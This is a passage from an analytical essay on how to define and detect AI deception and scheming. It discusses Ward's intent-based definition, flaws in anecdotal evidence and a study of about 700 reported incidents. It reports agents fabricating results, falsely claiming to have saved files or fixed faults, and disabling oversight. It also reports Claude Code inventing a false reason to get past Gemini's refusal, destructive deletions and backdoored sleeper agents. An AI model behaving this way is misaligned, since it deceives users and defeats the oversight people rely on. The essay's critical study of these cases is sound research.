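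It's hard to see what result could settle the matter, since everything a model does comes from its training and input. People also learn to lie from other people, and we still hold them responsible for their lies. A strategy's origin may matter for deciding whether a model has its own goals, but it matters less for deciding whether a particular false statement was an accident.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites tests in which leading models disabled oversight mechanisms and slipped errors into their work, although nobody had trained them to deceive. It concludes that the models developed deception as a means to other ends, which is the inference Shkolnikov warns against. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prompt in one of those tests told the model to achieve its goal "at all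 costs" and that nothing else mattered. The researchers had therefore supplied the goal and the pressure to achieve it, though not the tactic.

### A test for intent

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that requires intent but not consciousness. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a system S deceives a target T about a claim if:

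1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the claim, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the claim.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. A system believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does, meaning that it would be willing to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

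Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. S is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. T can't see which, but sees whether S defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. S earns 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits its strength, which for a weak S is retreating. The scores for a weak S are:

| Action | If T attacks only after a retreat | If T never attacks |
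|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

If T attacks only after a retreat, a weak S does best to defend, because T then takes S for strong and holds back. If T were certain to hold back anyway, S would retreat and collect 3 points, so S defends to prevent the attack. S also knows that it is weak, so it meets all three conditions.

Suppose a chatbot repeats the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a user believes it and stops cracking hers. She has a false belief, so the second condition holds. If the chatbot treats the claim as true in everything it writes, it believes the claim in this behavioural sense and has made an honest mistake. If it gets the facts right elsewhere, whether it deceived her depends on intent. A model that is only imitating common text would write the same sentence even if she had already decided to stop, because her decision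 was never its reason for writing it. Ward's definition would therefore not count this as deception, whereas Park and colleagues do.

Park and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that language models gave more of these inaccurate answers to users who appeared less educated. This makes the case harder, because the pattern could come from targeting people who are less able to check, or from imitation, if misconceptions are more common in the kind of text that the user's message resembles. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary whether the user can check the answer while keeping the user's apparent education the same.

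The definition is ambiguous for models trained on human approval. Even if approval were guaranteed in its next conversation, a model like the one Wen and colleagues studied would still write persuasive wrong answers, because its weights are fixed. But if approval had been guaranteed throughout its training, it would have had no incentive to learn to write them. Whether the model intends to persuade people therefore depends on whether "would act differently" includes how it would act after different training.

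In small games, a program can check the three conditions in every possible situation. Sahbane and colleagues used this check during training to reject deceptive strategies, and in both of their games the system learned the best honest one. They warn that checking every situation may be impractical in larger problems. With a chatbot, researchers can test only some of the possible changes to what the user knows, wants or is about to do.

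### What ape-language research got wrong

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Observations like this convinced many researchers that apes could combine words to express new ideas. But the researchers had recorded the most impressive moments without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

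The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs, much as the horse Hans's questioners had given him the answers. In one 16-sign "sentence," Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. He may simply have learned that he would get the treat sooner if he kept signing.

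Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming" risks repeating these mistakes. *Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the system's developers or users did not intend. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker would solve an online puzzle for it. Park and colleagues list this as strategic deception, but Summerfield and colleagues add that a researcher had suggested hiring someone through the website TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The full prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher's hints contributed to the lie.

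They also ask for control conditions. If a model is told both to finish its task and to shut down, and it sometimes finishes the task, this may look like resistance to shutdown. A harmless control would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If its answers varied just as often, the shutdown result might show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently.

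Another of their examples is a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One call can't show whether he is cheating or mistaken, but a pattern can help. Suppose he makes 20 wrong calls and 18 of them favour him. If honest errors were equally likely to favour either player, 18 or more would favour him only about once in 5,000 times, so poor eyesight alone is an unlikely explanation. He might still be sincere, because people sometimes see what they hope to see, but his errors would still depend on what benefits him.

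Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a danger. They also acknowledge that AI, unlike chimpanzees, improves quickly, so a study that waits for every control condition could be out of date before it is published.

### Nearly 700 reports of scheming

The largest collection of such anecdotes comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model narrowed these to 183,420, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

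The label "scheming-related" is broader than scheming, since it includes disobedience without concealment. Most of the 698 incidents (516) scored 5, which means that scheming seemed more plausible than an ordinary error but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report had credibility problems. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In a trial on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with those of human experts slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other. The scoring is therefore reasonably consistent, but Claude and the experts judged the same screenshots and could all have misread the cause.

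Many of the reports depend on what the system wrote afterwards. One agent presented invented results for an investment strategy and later said it had done so "to sound authoritative". Another made up data so that a software fault would appear fixed, and gave as its reason "so you'd stop being angry". These apparent confessions were produced after the fact, like the 7 in the guessing game, and the agents may have generated them to fit the user's accusation.

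In another incident, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files that existed only in its working text. It confirmed this both times the user asked, and the data was lost. The model could have been covering up a failure or confusing its own text with files on the disk. To test this, a developer could replay the conversation with a list of the files actually on the disk. If the false claim disappeared, confusion would be the better explanation.

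In a stronger candidate for strategy, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then rewrote the request to say the transcript would help people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Claude Code gave this false reason only after the refusal, and the reason was suited to overcoming it, as Ward's condition about intent would require. But this is one user's report, and nobody knows how often the same agent accepts a refusal.

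The study's most widely repeated result is that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The study counts reports and has no figure for how often people used these systems, so it doesn't show that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October", as the news site Common Dreams reported. If agents had carried out a million tasks in the first month and five million in the last, the rate would have been about 65 reports per million tasks in the first month and 64 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more online discussion doesn't explain the whole increase. But several popular agents came out during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use could explain it.

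The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, also omits the caveats. Its automatically generated summary describes nearly 700 documented cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and behaving deceptively. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that later accounts tend to drop researchers' caveats about preliminary results.

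The reports are better evidence of harm. In one, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student work. In another, a Google coding tool that was supposed to clear a cache erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. An agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that misunderstanding or poor judgment may explain the most serious losses better than scheming. Developers can require confirmation for deletions and large payments without knowing which explanation is right.

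Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A patient who reports a rash after taking a pill doesn't know whether the pill caused it, but investigators can still use a cluster of reports to decide where to look. The 698 incidents probably understate the total, since many users don't post their experiences and many companies forbid it.

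### Judging by the effect

People who prefer functional definitions argue that searching for intent can distract from the danger. Park and colleagues write that debates about definitions "will provide little comfort" if AI systems go on spreading false beliefs and undermining trust. Someone who loses money because of a false report loses the same amount whatever produced it.

Starace and colleagues apply the same principle to research on deceptive AI. They propose basing safeguards on how much harm a project could do, whatever the researchers intend, as biology laboratories do with dangerous organisms. Each project would get five risk scores, including one for severity and one for reversibility, and the worst score would determine the precautions.

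This is a good argument about when to act but a weaker one about what to do. Giving a model access to a library may solve the problem if it invents citations because it lacks real ones, but it may keep inventing them if the cause is that readers reward confident references.

Chen, Fang and colleagues propose testing whether a falsehood depends on its benefit, which can distinguish an accident from a strategy without asking about intent. For them to count it as deception, the falsehood must also recur in similar situations and change what people believe and do. Experimenters can test all three conditions by changing the benefit and repeating the task. Shkolnikov's test for utility misattribution also depends on changing the benefit, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about which experiments to run.

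### How an accident becomes a habit

Training can turn a random error into a pattern that meets the functional definition. Suppose an agent that fails a task reports success by mistake 10 percent of the time and admits failure otherwise. Users can't easily check, and they approve of 80 percent of the false reports but only 40 percent of the honest ones. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of report by its approval rate and then rescales the total to 100 percent. After one round, the share of false reports is

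(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18 percent.

The odds of a false report double with every round. After five rounds, 78 percent of failures end in a false report of success. The first false reports were accidents and nobody asked for more of them, but they are now so common because of users' false beliefs.

Starace and colleagues fear that such habits would be hard to remove. In the sleeper agent experiments they cite, standard safety training failed to eliminate the planted behaviour, and one method made the models better at hiding it. They expect unplanned deception to be even harder to remove, because developers don't know it is there. But the sleeper agents misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared, which made the fault easy to miss during training. A habit of falsely reporting success would show up in ordinary use, where developers could compare the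 reports with the logs and train against it.

They could also find out what the agent has learned by varying whether the user can see the test results. An agent that falsely claims success either way has a crude habit that happens to be rewarded. If an agent makes false claims only when the user can't check them, its behaviour depends on whether the claim could mislead someone, and "accident" no longer describes it well, even though the habit began as one.
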